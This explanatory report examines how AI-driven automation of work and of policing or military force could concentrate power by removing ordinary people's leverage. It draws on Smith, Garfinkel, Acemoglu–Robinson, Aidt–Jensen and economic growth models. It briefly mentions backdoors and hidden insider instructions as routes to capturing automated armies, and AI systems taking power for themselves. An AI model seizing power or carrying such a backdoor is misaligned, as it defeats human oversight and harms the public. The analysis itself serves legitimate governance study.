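# How control of productive AI and automated enforcement could concentrate power

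## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

AI-enabled concentration of power is a topic in AI governance and political economy. The concern is that a few people could gain lasting control of an economy or a state if machines took over tasks for which owners and rulers have so far needed large numbers of people. Those tasks include farm and factory work and the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers. Ordinary people have had much of their influence over the powerful because they could refuse to do necessary work.

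### The two halves of the claim

The claim has two parts, one about production and one about enforcement. Productive AI here means AI systems and robots that do work employers now pay people to do. If these machines did most of the work, owners and governments would no longer need most people's labour. Automated enforcement means surveillance, policing or military force that machines carry out, with few or no people whose cooperation matters. A ruler today needs thousands of people to carry out orders, such as an order to clear a public square, and those people might refuse. With automated enforcement, a ruler would need the obedience of very few people.

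On this account, people stand to lose leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs or by threatening it with a loss. The forum essay *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* stresses that losing leverage is different from losing income. If the owners of the machines paid everyone a comfortable allowance, the recipients could live well but would have nothing to withhold if the payments shrank. Social scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes a promise to share later, because whoever makes it will have no reason to keep it. In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke describes the same problem between states: a rising power can accept terms today and insist on better ones once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight at once.

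Economists study the production half of the claim by tracking how national income is split between the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. How automation changes this split depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines can replace workers. The elasticity is above 1 if firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by more than 1% when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. Accumulating machines raises the capital share when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1. The limiting case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work. A government in an economy with AGI might come to resemble a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes on its citizens'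 work.

The part of the claim about enforcement uses terms from political science. A leader's winning coalition is the group of people whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. It normally includes at least some of those who command and carry weapons, because soldiers, police or officials may defect, meaning that they refuse orders or join the opposition. If machines did the same work and could not refuse, a leader would need to keep fewer people content.

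### How ordinary people press the powerful

The two halves bear on different kinds of pressure.

| Form of leverage | How it works | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Workers stop work, and owners lose output | Productive AI that can replace the strikers |
| Tax refusal | Citizens withhold money the government needs | Productive AI, once revenue comes from machines and not from wages |
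| Voting | Citizens remove leaders through a count that officials, courts and armed forces honour | Neither half directly; both make it cheaper to ignore the result |
| Protest | Crowds disrupt business and make the police choose whether to disperse them | Mainly automated enforcement; productive AI too, where crowds no longer halt any work |
| Refusal to serve | Soldiers, police or officials do not carry out orders | Automated enforcement |
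| Revolt | People threaten to take power or property by force | Automated enforcement |

Voting fits the scheme least well. A vote has no force of its own, and a defeated president leaves office partly out of respect for the law and partly because staying would bring strikes, mass protests and mutinies. People dispute how much each reason matters, and much of the wider argument depends on the answer.

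AI surveillance can also weaken protest before it starts. In *1984 finally has arrived*, Kling quotes the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who argue that AI lets despots monitor their opponents with far fewer resources than human watchers require. Citizens who assume the state is watching then change their behaviour, so the regime needs less physical repression.

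The alarming version of the claim requires both automated work and automated enforcement, because either alone would leave ordinary people with some leverage. If only work were automated, a jobless majority could vote for redistribution, and human soldiers with jobless relatives might refuse to stop it. A general strike would still deprive the owners of income if machines patrolled the streets but people did the work.

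### From Orwell to the Robot Lords

The enforcement half of the claim has a clear forerunner in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay Orwell (1945) wrote for the newspaper *Tribune*. He argued that, with some exceptions, ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. His rule implied that the atomic bomb would favour despotism.

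Both halves of the claim appeared together in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He imagined a tiny elite that controlled large systems of machines, had better techniques for controlling the masses, and no longer needed their work. The passage reached a wide audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in *Wired*. Joy himself worried mainly about destructive technologies that copy themselves, as The Register pointed out in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), though readers sometimes took the passage for his own thesis.

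The best-known statement of the claim came from Noah Smith, an economics blogger who then taught finance at Stony Brook University. His earlier argument had covered only production. In a piece for *The Atlantic*, he imagined a $5 robot that could do everything a person can do, only better, and concluded that the person would be as obsolete as a horse. Parramore (2013), in *Obsolete Humans?*, was unconvinced. She recalled that productivity had also jumped in the 1990s, when nobody feared the machines because the economy was doing well.

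A year later Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, added the armies. He published the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, on March 11, 2014, and the business site Quartz printed it as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. (Smith has since dated the Quartz version to 2013, which looks like a slip: the magazine First Things, in *The New Gunpowder* (2014), was discussing the argument on March 17, 2014.)

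The essay starts in 1400. In Smith's telling, mounted noblemen who trained all their lives had dominated the battlefield for centuries. Then the gun let a farmer with two weeks of practice shoot a nobleman off his horse. After that, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people rather than on the loyalty of a few highly trained nobles. Smith calls this period the Age of the Gun and equates it with "People Power". Bombers and tanks did not end it, because they are expensive, and infantry with cheap rifles could still make a long war ruinous for a rich country, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

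Smith grants that People Power did not always mean freedom, since mass movements also built the tyrannies of Stalin and Mao. But those rulers had to win popular support to stay in power, and their regimes softened when enough people changed their minds. He expects robot armies to remove that check, with the turning point coming when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale. A tyranny enforced by robots could survive any shift in popular opinion.

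Smith then connected this to jobs. The usual last resort for mass unemployment is redistribution, but that requires taxing the rich, and rich people with private robot armies could refuse to pay. Many people worried about a day when the richest 1% no longer needed everyone else, but Smith wrote that "what's really scary is when they don't fear the 99% either". He compared such a country with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments rely on revenue from natural resources and spend heavily to prevent revolt, and asked what those governments would do as repression got cheaper.

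Smith ends with a world where the Robot Lords live in walled enclaves with robot servants and robot guards. The people outside cannot even fall back on subsistence, because robots also guard the farms and the mines. Outsiders can enter the enclaves only through rare talent or as novelty slaves. Smith presents this as a thought experiment and is unsure of its historical basis. The end of the gun era threatens people's freedom from aristocrats only if the gun won them that freedom, and he allows that the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship may have done so instead.

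The essay has weaknesses besides the one that hedge covers. Orwell's list of democratic weapons includes the longbow, which took years to master. A weapon can therefore be cheap but hard to use, so Orwell and Smith are not describing quite the same cause. Smith also moves from "the rich" to "the rich with armies" without explaining how private owners would acquire military force, which governments now guard closely. A state that owned all the robots is at least as plausible an outcome as his enclaves, and it would pose a different problem.

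Eleven years later, in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), which Asia Times republished, Smith called his prediction "utterly vindicated" by the war in Ukraine. He quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that drones cause most daily casualties and that very little Ukrainian infantry remains at the front. This is good evidence that drones can displace riflemen, but much weaker evidence for the loss of People Power, because an army that relies on drones still needs pilots and mechanics, who can refuse orders. Smith says in the same piece that humans still pilot the drones, and that skilled pilots are scarce enough to limit how many drones an army can fly. Kofman notes that casualties have shifted towards drone operators and logistics troops.

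Later writers have mostly treated the idea more theoretically. In political science, Gartzke (2020), in *Democracy and Robots*, combined its two halves, arguing that the masses lose value as workers and soldiers while robotic police make them easier to control. Boix, in a chapter on AI and democracy, traces the production half through employment, inequality and the ownership of capital. Ben Garfinkel asked in an essay whether democracy might be a passing phase, and von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews which of democracy's historical causes automation could remove. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, count shifts in power and wealth among AI's "foundational" effects, separate from its effects on what voters believe and how elections run. In economics, Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes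 an end to the mutual dependence of classes and calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. In AI safety, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that citizens who pay less tax are easier to push aside, a worry others call the intelligence curse.

### Who takes power, and how

Smith's essay leaves open whether anyone plans the outcome. Gradual concentration can happen without a plan. Each firm replaces staff because its rivals do, each ministry buys the cheaper system, and after enough ordinary decisions most people have little bargaining power left. In a deliberate seizure, a person or group takes power on purpose. *AI-enabled power grabs*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a small group that uses AI to take control of economies, militaries and governments. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have examined how such a group might do this.

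Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, make a related distinction between sudden and gradual gains of power. Their example of a sudden gain is the Spanish conquest in the Americas. For a gradual one, they imagine the labour share falling to near zero, so that the minority who own most of the capital control the future. A gradual gain can still be intentional, since a patient conspirator may take decades. Clarke and Whittlestone also separate obtaining power from retaining it. Automated enforcement may matter more for retaining power, because a dictator who came to power by ordinary means could still use obedient machines to stay there.

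Clarke and Whittlestone separately discuss the possibility that AI systems could take power for themselves. That danger comes from machines whose goals differ from those of the people who built them, whereas the danger in this report comes from machines that obey their operators. Smith drew this contrast by writing that people should fear the Robot Lords and not Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Evidence that AI systems disobey their operators therefore supports the first concern and, to some extent, weakens the second.

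### What the case needs

The argument depends on four premises. The first is that machines are capable enough to replace people, which is a high bar. Gartzke observes in *Blood and robots* that armies have long tried to substitute machines for soldiers and have succeeded only in part, because combat needs human judgement. Partial automation may even give the people who remain more leverage, since a few hundred indispensable technicians can stop a system that once took a hundred thousand workers to stop.

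Ownership must also be concentrated. If most households held a real stake in the machines, they would keep some leverage as owners even as they lost leverage as workers. But even if a company's shares were widely held, a few people could still control its robots.

Concentrating power this way requires machines that obey whoever controls them. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* assumes that operators can make AI systems do what they want, which its author concedes is "a tall ask". Someone could also capture an automated army that another person built, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists backdoors, instructions hidden by insiders and cyberattacks among the ways to do it.

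The remaining premise, that institutions are weak, is the hardest to assess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly notes that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that one must still explain why the available means of correction fail. The post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* offers a possible explanation, arguing that courts, parties and civil society depend on the underlying distribution of power. If that is right, institutions would weaken because people had lost their leverage, and this premise would partly follow from the other three. Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises as if they were independent would then make the whole case look less likely than it is. But if laws and habits can hold without the threat of strikes or mutinies, a country could automate nearly everything and remain a democracy.

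## Why have rulers and owners had to bargain with ordinary people?

Whether a democracy could survive ordinary people losing their leverage depends partly on why they got the vote. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) covers twelve western European countries from 1820 to 1938. Only two of them, Britain and France, held regular national elections in 1820, but by 1938 all twelve had at some point given every man the vote. These reforms are puzzling because the kings and parliaments that passed them mostly represented the rich, who had good reason to expect that poorer voters would tax them.

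### Why a promise was not enough

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in a well-known 2000 paper that the rich shared power because they feared a revolution, which would take far more from them than taxes would. Fear alone doesn't explain why the rich gave people votes, since a frightened government could have given them money instead. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the choice to a commitment problem.

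Suppose the harvest fails and angry crowds fill the capital. The king offers cheap bread and lower taxes. If the crowds accept and go home, they lose their organisation, and once food is plentiful again the king has no reason to keep his promises. Offering them the vote is more believable because it changes who will set taxes after the unrest ends. In this theory, as Aidt and Franck (2015) describe it, reform is a rational response to a temporary threat because rulers can credibly commit to it.

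In this theory, if workers could threaten a revolt every year, the rich could keep buying them off without giving them the vote, because workers could punish a broken promise at once. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, with its powerful socialist movement, set up public insurance for workers long before it became a full democracy.

Rulers can also use force against the crowds. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the theory, rulers prefer repression to reform if repression takes few resources or if they would lose a great deal under democracy. The threat of revolution does not depend directly on people's usefulness at work, since jobless people can revolt too. Productive AI alone would therefore not remove that threat, though it might make the rich more determined to resist democracy if they came to own nearly everything. Automated enforcement would weaken the threat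 directly by reducing the resources needed for repression.

### Revolutions next door

The theory is hard to test because nobody recorded how frightened each government was, so Aidt and Jensen looked at revolutions in other countries instead. A revolution in Paris gave radicals in Copenhagen an example to follow and the Danish king a reason to worry. In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, the king promised the crowd outside his palace a wider franchise. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* lists Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands as other countries that reformed after that year's revolutions.

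Aidt and Jensen counted 42 revolutionary events in Europe over the whole period and used 16 major ones in their main analysis. To qualify, an event had to last at least a month and involve rival armed groups that controlled important parts of the state and had substantial popular support. They left out coups and civil wars and, when measuring the threat to a country, that country's own revolutions.

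Aidt and Jensen found that one extra revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. The estimated long-run effect is larger, around 30 points, because most of the franchise in one year carries over to the next. In their analysis of the timing of reforms, one extra revolution raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%. The effect on the franchise was stronger in countries closer to the revolution and in more equal countries, where the rich had less to fear from majority rule. However, they had inequality data for only some countries, and inequality varied little among them.

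Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To test this, Aidt and Jensen counted each country's prominent supporters of liberal or radical ideas, such as John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo. These counts had no statistically significant effect on the franchise, while the effect of revolutions remained. News of a revolution might also have helped reformers within the elite win arguments, without frightening anyone. In that case, news of peaceful reforms abroad should have helped them too. Such news made no difference to the share of men who could vote, but it did make reform more likely in the analysis of when reforms happened, so this explanation remains possible.

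A bigger limitation is that all of Europe heard about the same revolutions in the same few years. When Aidt and Jensen control for anything that affected every country in a given year, most of the variation in their measure disappears, and what remains comes largely from how far each capital was from the fighting. Their basic estimate is then only slightly smaller but less certain. The study gives good evidence that reforms followed revolutions abroad, and somewhat weaker evidence that fear was the reason.

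Britain's Reform Act of 1832 shows how fear could work alongside peaceful pressure. Lord Grey, the prime minister who carried it, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In an early paper on the Act, Aidt and Franck found that political violence affected the 1831 general election, which the reformers needed to win. Demonstrations, meetings and petitions then influenced how members of parliament voted on the bill, but violence did not. Rulers also gave away as little as they could. Across Europe, they often kept control of an upper chamber that could block new laws, and open ballots let landlords and employers see how people voted.

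Fear of revolution seems to have led elites to grant welfare as well as votes. Cronin, in *Labor Insurgency and Class Formation*, describes the strikes just after the First World War as the greatest wave in the history of Europe's workers. The Bolsheviks had recently taken power in Russia, and *Reforming to Survive*, a book on the Bolshevik origins of social policy, argues that elites elsewhere responded with concessions such as shorter working hours. The book includes a case study of Norway from 1915 to 1924.

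### Soldiers and miners

Rulers have also needed people to fight. Many historians argue that governments which asked millions of men to risk their lives had to offer them something in return. Governments did not always need armies that large. To find out when and why they began to need them, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 (*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, 2012).

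Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of the mass army to the railway. Earlier armies carried their food by wagon or took it from the farms they passed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. The researchers compared years of war before and after 1859, when France became the first country to make major military use of trains. Armies after that date were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher, a large increase given that the eighteenth-century average was 1.6%. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army.

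The share fell again by about two points after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical and governments could strike distant targets without sending large armies. This evidence is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and nuclear weapons had also changed their war plans. Still, it suggests that technology created rulers' need for mass armies and later reduced it, long before autonomous drones existed.

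The link from mass armies to the vote is looser. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war went with a rise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but war did not help predict when reforms came. The reforms of the 1830s and 1848 also came too early for armies moved by rail to explain them. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, at least on paper, yet from 1849 to 1918 it gave richer men's votes more weight. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, three decades before its first elected parliament. The need for soldiers may help explain the reforms around the end of the First World War, but a government could conscript men for decades without giving them much say.

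Onorato and colleagues cite other research linking mass warfare to progressive taxes, welfare states and a falling share of income for the rich. Mass armies may therefore have contributed more to redistribution than to the expansion of voting rights.

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell makes a similar argument about energy in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). By the late nineteenth century, industrial cities ran on coal, which reached them through a few mines, railway lines and docks. Miners worked underground, where managers could not easily watch them. If they stopped work together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off a country's energy. Mitchell argues that this power helped workers win the vote and the welfare state.

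Oil gave workers fewer such chances. It needs a smaller workforce, which stays above ground where managers can supervise it. Pumps and pipelines move much of the oil, and a tanker can change course if dockers close a port. So Mitchell thinks the switch from coal to oil weakened organised labour even though energy remained as valuable as ever. On his account, workers' leverage comes from their ability to stop the supply, so they can lose it even as the economy grows more dependent on the product.

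Mitchell's argument is a historical interpretation, not a statistical test, and some cases do not fit it. Striking oil workers shut down most of Iran's production in 1978 and helped bring down the Shah. In South Africa, black miners dug the coal that powered the economy but could not vote in national elections until 1994.

### Other reasons to share power

Some economists and political scientists think the rich extended the vote for reasons of their own. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that the rich disagreed among themselves. When few people can vote, politicians can win elections by handing favours to small groups at everyone else's expense. As more people gain the vote, buying support this way becomes too expensive, so politicians offer things that benefit everyone, such as sewers and clean water. A majority of existing voters may therefore gain from a wider franchise,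 even if nobody threatens them. They apply this argument to nineteenth-century Britain, whose fast-growing cities badly needed both sewers and clean water.

This theory gives more reason for hope about automation because it does not depend on workers' leverage. Divided elites might still want a large electorate to keep politicians from serving a few favourites. But elites would want this only if they cared about public services, and rich people whose own machines supplied their water, medicine and security might not.

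Ben Ansell and David Samuels stress a different division, between people who own wealth and people who control the state. New industrialists feared that rulers would seize their property and saw elected government as protection. The owners of productive AI could fear a president with a robot army for the same reason, and so have reason to defend courts and parliaments. They would have less reason to defend everyone's right to vote, since a parliament elected only by owners could protect property just as well.

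Modernisation theory holds that rising incomes and better education lead to democracy. In Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!*, measures of income, schooling and city growth mostly had no significant effect, although income did help explain when reforms happened. An earlier preprint said that the theory received "little support", but Aidt and Jensen later stressed that they had not designed the study to test rival theories. Automation could strengthen democracy by making countries richer if wealth and education sustain it directly. But if they helped only because they made workers harder to replace, the benefit would disappear once machines could replace those workers.

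Others attribute democracy to beliefs. The sociologist Robert Woodberry argued in 2012 that Protestant missionaries spread printing, mass schooling and voluntary associations. He found that their historical presence accounts for about half of the variation in democracy across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. This is a correlation, and missionaries did not choose their destinations at random. But if he is broadly right, people might keep supporting democracy after losing their leverage, because their belief in it did not depend on the value of their work.

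### Useful people without power

Workers whom rulers needed but forced to work are the hardest cases for any theory that explains bargaining power by usefulness. Shortly before the Civil War, cotton made up more than half of American exports, and enslaved people grew most of it. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour can encourage slavery and serfdom. Where land is plentiful, free workers can leave and farm for themselves, so landowners have a strong motive to hold them by force. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, workers in England eventually won higher wages and more freedom, while lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries.

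Women's work was also indispensable, but most European countries denied women the vote until the twentieth century. Aidt and Jensen do not try to explain women's suffrage, so their results cannot show whether threats played the same role in winning women the vote.

Valuable work therefore gives people leverage only if they can withhold it, by striking, leaving or hiding some of what they produce. The political scientist David Stasavage similarly argues that older forms of shared rule, in which councils limited what a ruler could do, declined as states grew, rulers found new ways to monitor production and people found it harder to move away. AI surveillance could weaken workers in the same way even before machines could do their jobs. Once machines could do all the work, rulers would lose their economic reasons both to enslave people and to keep them healthy and educated.

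### Is democracy a fad?

In the essay *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) based a forecast on this history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them have been dictatorships. Garfinkel calls a state a proper democracy if a large part of the population can vote, officials count the votes fairly accurately and equally, and the votes at least indirectly decide who holds power. Such states have been common for two centuries at most.

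Social trends of that length often reverse. Democracy spread in ancient Greece and died out after a few centuries. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe around 1500 and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth century. Garfinkel admits that other trends have lasted, including the spread of Christianity and Islam, so he treats the record as a reason for doubt, not proof of decline.

He finds Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of democracy's rise partly convincing. In his telling, industrialisation gave the rich less to fear from democracy. A government can divide a large estate among farmers, but dividing a car factory would probably ruin it, and manufacturers can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from public schools because they needed educated workers. Industrialisation also made it riskier for the rich to refuse reform, because crowds could gather more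 easily in cities, armies depended on ordinary recruits, and unrest in one place could disrupt factories far away.

Automation could reverse all of this. The rich would have less to fear from strikes, mutinies and revolts. They would also have more to lose from democracy, because many people might live on welfare payments and vote for much larger ones, and the rich would no longer benefit from spending on other people's education. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy.

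He estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, assuming that people still exist and largely govern themselves. After reading comments on the essay, he lowered this to 65% and called the figure "mostly made-up".

The historical half of Garfinkel's argument depends heavily on which societies he counts. If he had looked only at industrial states, democracy would seem much more normal. If he had included the hunter-gatherers who lived before states, he would have found many groups that made decisions by consensus, though researchers disagree about how equal these societies were. His argument therefore depends mostly on his explanation of why democracy spread, and he acknowledges that industrialisation cannot explain why India is a long-standing democracy and China is not. Von Knebel agrees that modern democracy rests on unusual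 conditions, but the rival theories imply that automation would remove only some of them.

Garfinkel also gives two reasons why automation could help democracy. If it made everyone vastly richer, the rich might mind redistribution less, because half of an enormous fortune still buys almost anything they want. Machines could also count votes and enforce laws in ways that would be hard to tamper with. But he notes that the same machines could make a dictatorship permanent.

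Another reply is that democracy may outlast whatever caused it. Most of the historical evidence concerns how people won the vote, which is a different problem from taking it away. A king could refuse reform by leaving the existing system in place, but a president who cancels elections needs judges, officials and party members to go along, and each of them has reason to wait and see what the others do. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Garfinkel accepts that democratic institutions tend to last, but doubts that they could last for centuries without the conditions that produced them.

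The end of the mass army offers a partial test of whether ordinary people keep their gains when rulers need them less. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. But both cut their top rates of income tax steeply in the 1980s, and Scheve and Stasavage have argued in later work that the end of mass warfare removed one of the best arguments for taxing the rich heavily. The test is only partial because both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and still relied on human soldiers and police, who could refuse an order to close a parliament.

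## When does automation weaken workers' bargaining power?

After conscription ended, Britons and Americans could still put pressure on their governments by refusing to work. Economic statistics are little help in judging whether automation would remove this leverage too, because they mostly cover wages and the labour share. A strike's force comes from how much an employer or a country would lose if workers stopped. Neither wages nor the labour share measures that loss, which can shrink while wages rise.

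### A bargain over one job

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and could get 20 a day if she left. Economists call the 20 her outside option. If no other person or machine can do her job, the employer earns nothing without her, so together they gain 80 a day if she stays. If they split this surplus equally, her wage is 20 plus 40, or 60, and the employer keeps 40.

Now a machine that does the same job comes on the market for 50, so the employer could earn 50 without her. Keeping her adds only 30 to what the two could get separately. She gets half of that on top of the 20 she could earn elsewhere, so her wage is 35. If the cost of the machine drops to 20, there is nothing left to split and she earns 20. If it drops further, she loses the job.

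A worker can lose bargaining power because her employer could buy a machine to replace her, even if he never buys it and her skill and output stay the same. Automation can therefore weaken workers before it replaces any of them, and this would not appear in employment figures.

| Situation | Output | Wage | Labour share | Employer's daily loss in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do the job | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
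| A machine does the job for 50 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 15 |
| A machine does the job for 20 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| A machine doubles her output but cannot run without her | 200 | 110 | 55% | 90 |

The bottom row leaves out the cost of the machine. In that row, the worker's wage nearly doubles and a strike does more than twice the damage, but the labour share falls. Coal miners in the age of steam were in roughly this position.

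The strike column assumes that the employer can switch to the machine at once. Installing cranes or robots takes months or years, and until they are running, a strike hurts the employer as much as before. Software is usually quicker to install.

Welfare payments can raise a worker's wage and help her hold out for longer in a strike, but they can also reduce the employer's loss from the strike. If a government allowance raised her outside option from 20 to 40 while the machine cost 50, her wage would rise from 35 to 45, and the employer's loss in a strike would fall from 15 to 5.

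### Why substitutability matters

For a whole economy, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is the amount of labour, a sets the weight of capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If firms pay for each unit of capital and labour what it adds to output, the two shares of income stand in this ratio:

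capital share ÷ labour share = [a/(1−a)]·(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose owners of capital start with one third of income and workers with two thirds, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 0.5. Capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 1.58, and the capital share rises to 61%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and the capital share to about 5%.

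| Capital per worker | Capital share (σ = 2) | Wage (σ = 2) | Capital share (σ = 0.5) | Wage (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 33% | 1.0 | 33% | 1.0 |
| Tenfold | 61% | 1.7 | 5% | 2.0 |
| Hundredfold | 83% | 4.0 | 0.5% | 2.2 |

Whether more machines raise or lower owners' income relative to wages depends on how fast the return on each machine falls as machines become plentiful. When machines can easily replace people, extra machines remain useful. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, ten times as much capital per worker cuts the return on each unit of capital to about a third of what it was relative to wages, so owners' total income still roughly triples relative to wages. When machines need people to work alongside them, extra machines mostly stand idle. A haulage firm with one driver gains almost nothing from a tenth lorry, and firms bid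 for the scarce drivers. With an elasticity of 0.5, the relative return falls to a hundredth of its earlier level, so owners' total income falls to a tenth of what it was relative to wages.

Wages rise in both cases. After a hundredfold increase, workers in the high-elasticity economy earn four times their old wage, although their share of income drops from 67% to 17%. They are still better paid than workers in the low-elasticity economy, who receive nearly all of its income, because that income has grown by only half.

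Economists disagree about how large the elasticity is. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25 in 2014, but Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put it well below 1 for American manufacturing, and many other studies find values below 1. These estimates come from periods when machines left many tasks to people. They are a poor guide to AGI because the formula holds technology fixed and only adds more of the same machines.

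### When machines take over more tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time as technology improves. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. By the reasoning above, this low elasticity should protect workers.

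As automation spreads, wages first rise and later fall. Each newly automated task raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes the people who did it into those remaining tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages climb until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. The drop ends when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks (about 91%). Only people can do the remaining tasks, but there are more people than those tasks can use, so some compete directly with machines and set the wage for everyone. The point at which the drop ends depends on how much capital there is per worker, and a low elasticity of substitution between tasks does not change it.

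Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in new capital. Automation makes labour more plentiful relative to the tasks that need it, while investment makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of this process with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never reach the end | They grow almost in step with output, at around 2% a year |
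| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton guessed in May 2023, so the table illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage collapses, ending at a little over a third of its starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year.

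The bout of automation could do lasting political harm, even though it looks the mildest of the three bad cases. Workers would have little bargaining power for most of a decade. A government that restricted unions during those years would not need to lift the restrictions when labour became scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also model a resource in fixed supply, such as certain minerals. If this resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even under business as usual. But societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing.

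### Restrepo's world with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth stalls or the price of that work explodes, from supplementary work, which doesn't need to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding people, science, logistics and policing. His examples of supplementary work are hospitality, the arts, customer support, the courts and possibly academic economics.

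In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. People may still work beside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but in both cases their wage has a ceiling. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes an AI system computing power that could earn $15 in some other use. No firm would pay a human bookkeeper more than $15 for that hour. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because each hour she works frees $15 worth of computing power for something else. Supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than their ceiling, because firms would find it worthwhile to automate them if they paid more.

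The ceiling stays fixed while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo compares the computing power of all human brains with that of all computers. If a brain performs at most 10^18 operations a second, ten billion brains perform at most 10^28. By one estimate, computers could eventually reach 10^54, which would leave people with a tiny fraction of income. But he puts computers' present capacity at about 10^21, equal to a thousand brains at that rate, so this outcome could be very far off.

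Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced with pre-AGI methods, they could still earn their old wages. If the rest of the economy paid them less than that, moving would raise total output, which cannot happen in a market that already uses everyone efficiently.

Korinek and Suh find that workers lose most of their wage, but they measure the loss from a different baseline than Restrepo does. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 60% of tasks and people are valuable because they do the rest. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines can do nothing. Workers can be better off than in a world without machines and still much worse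 off than they are now.

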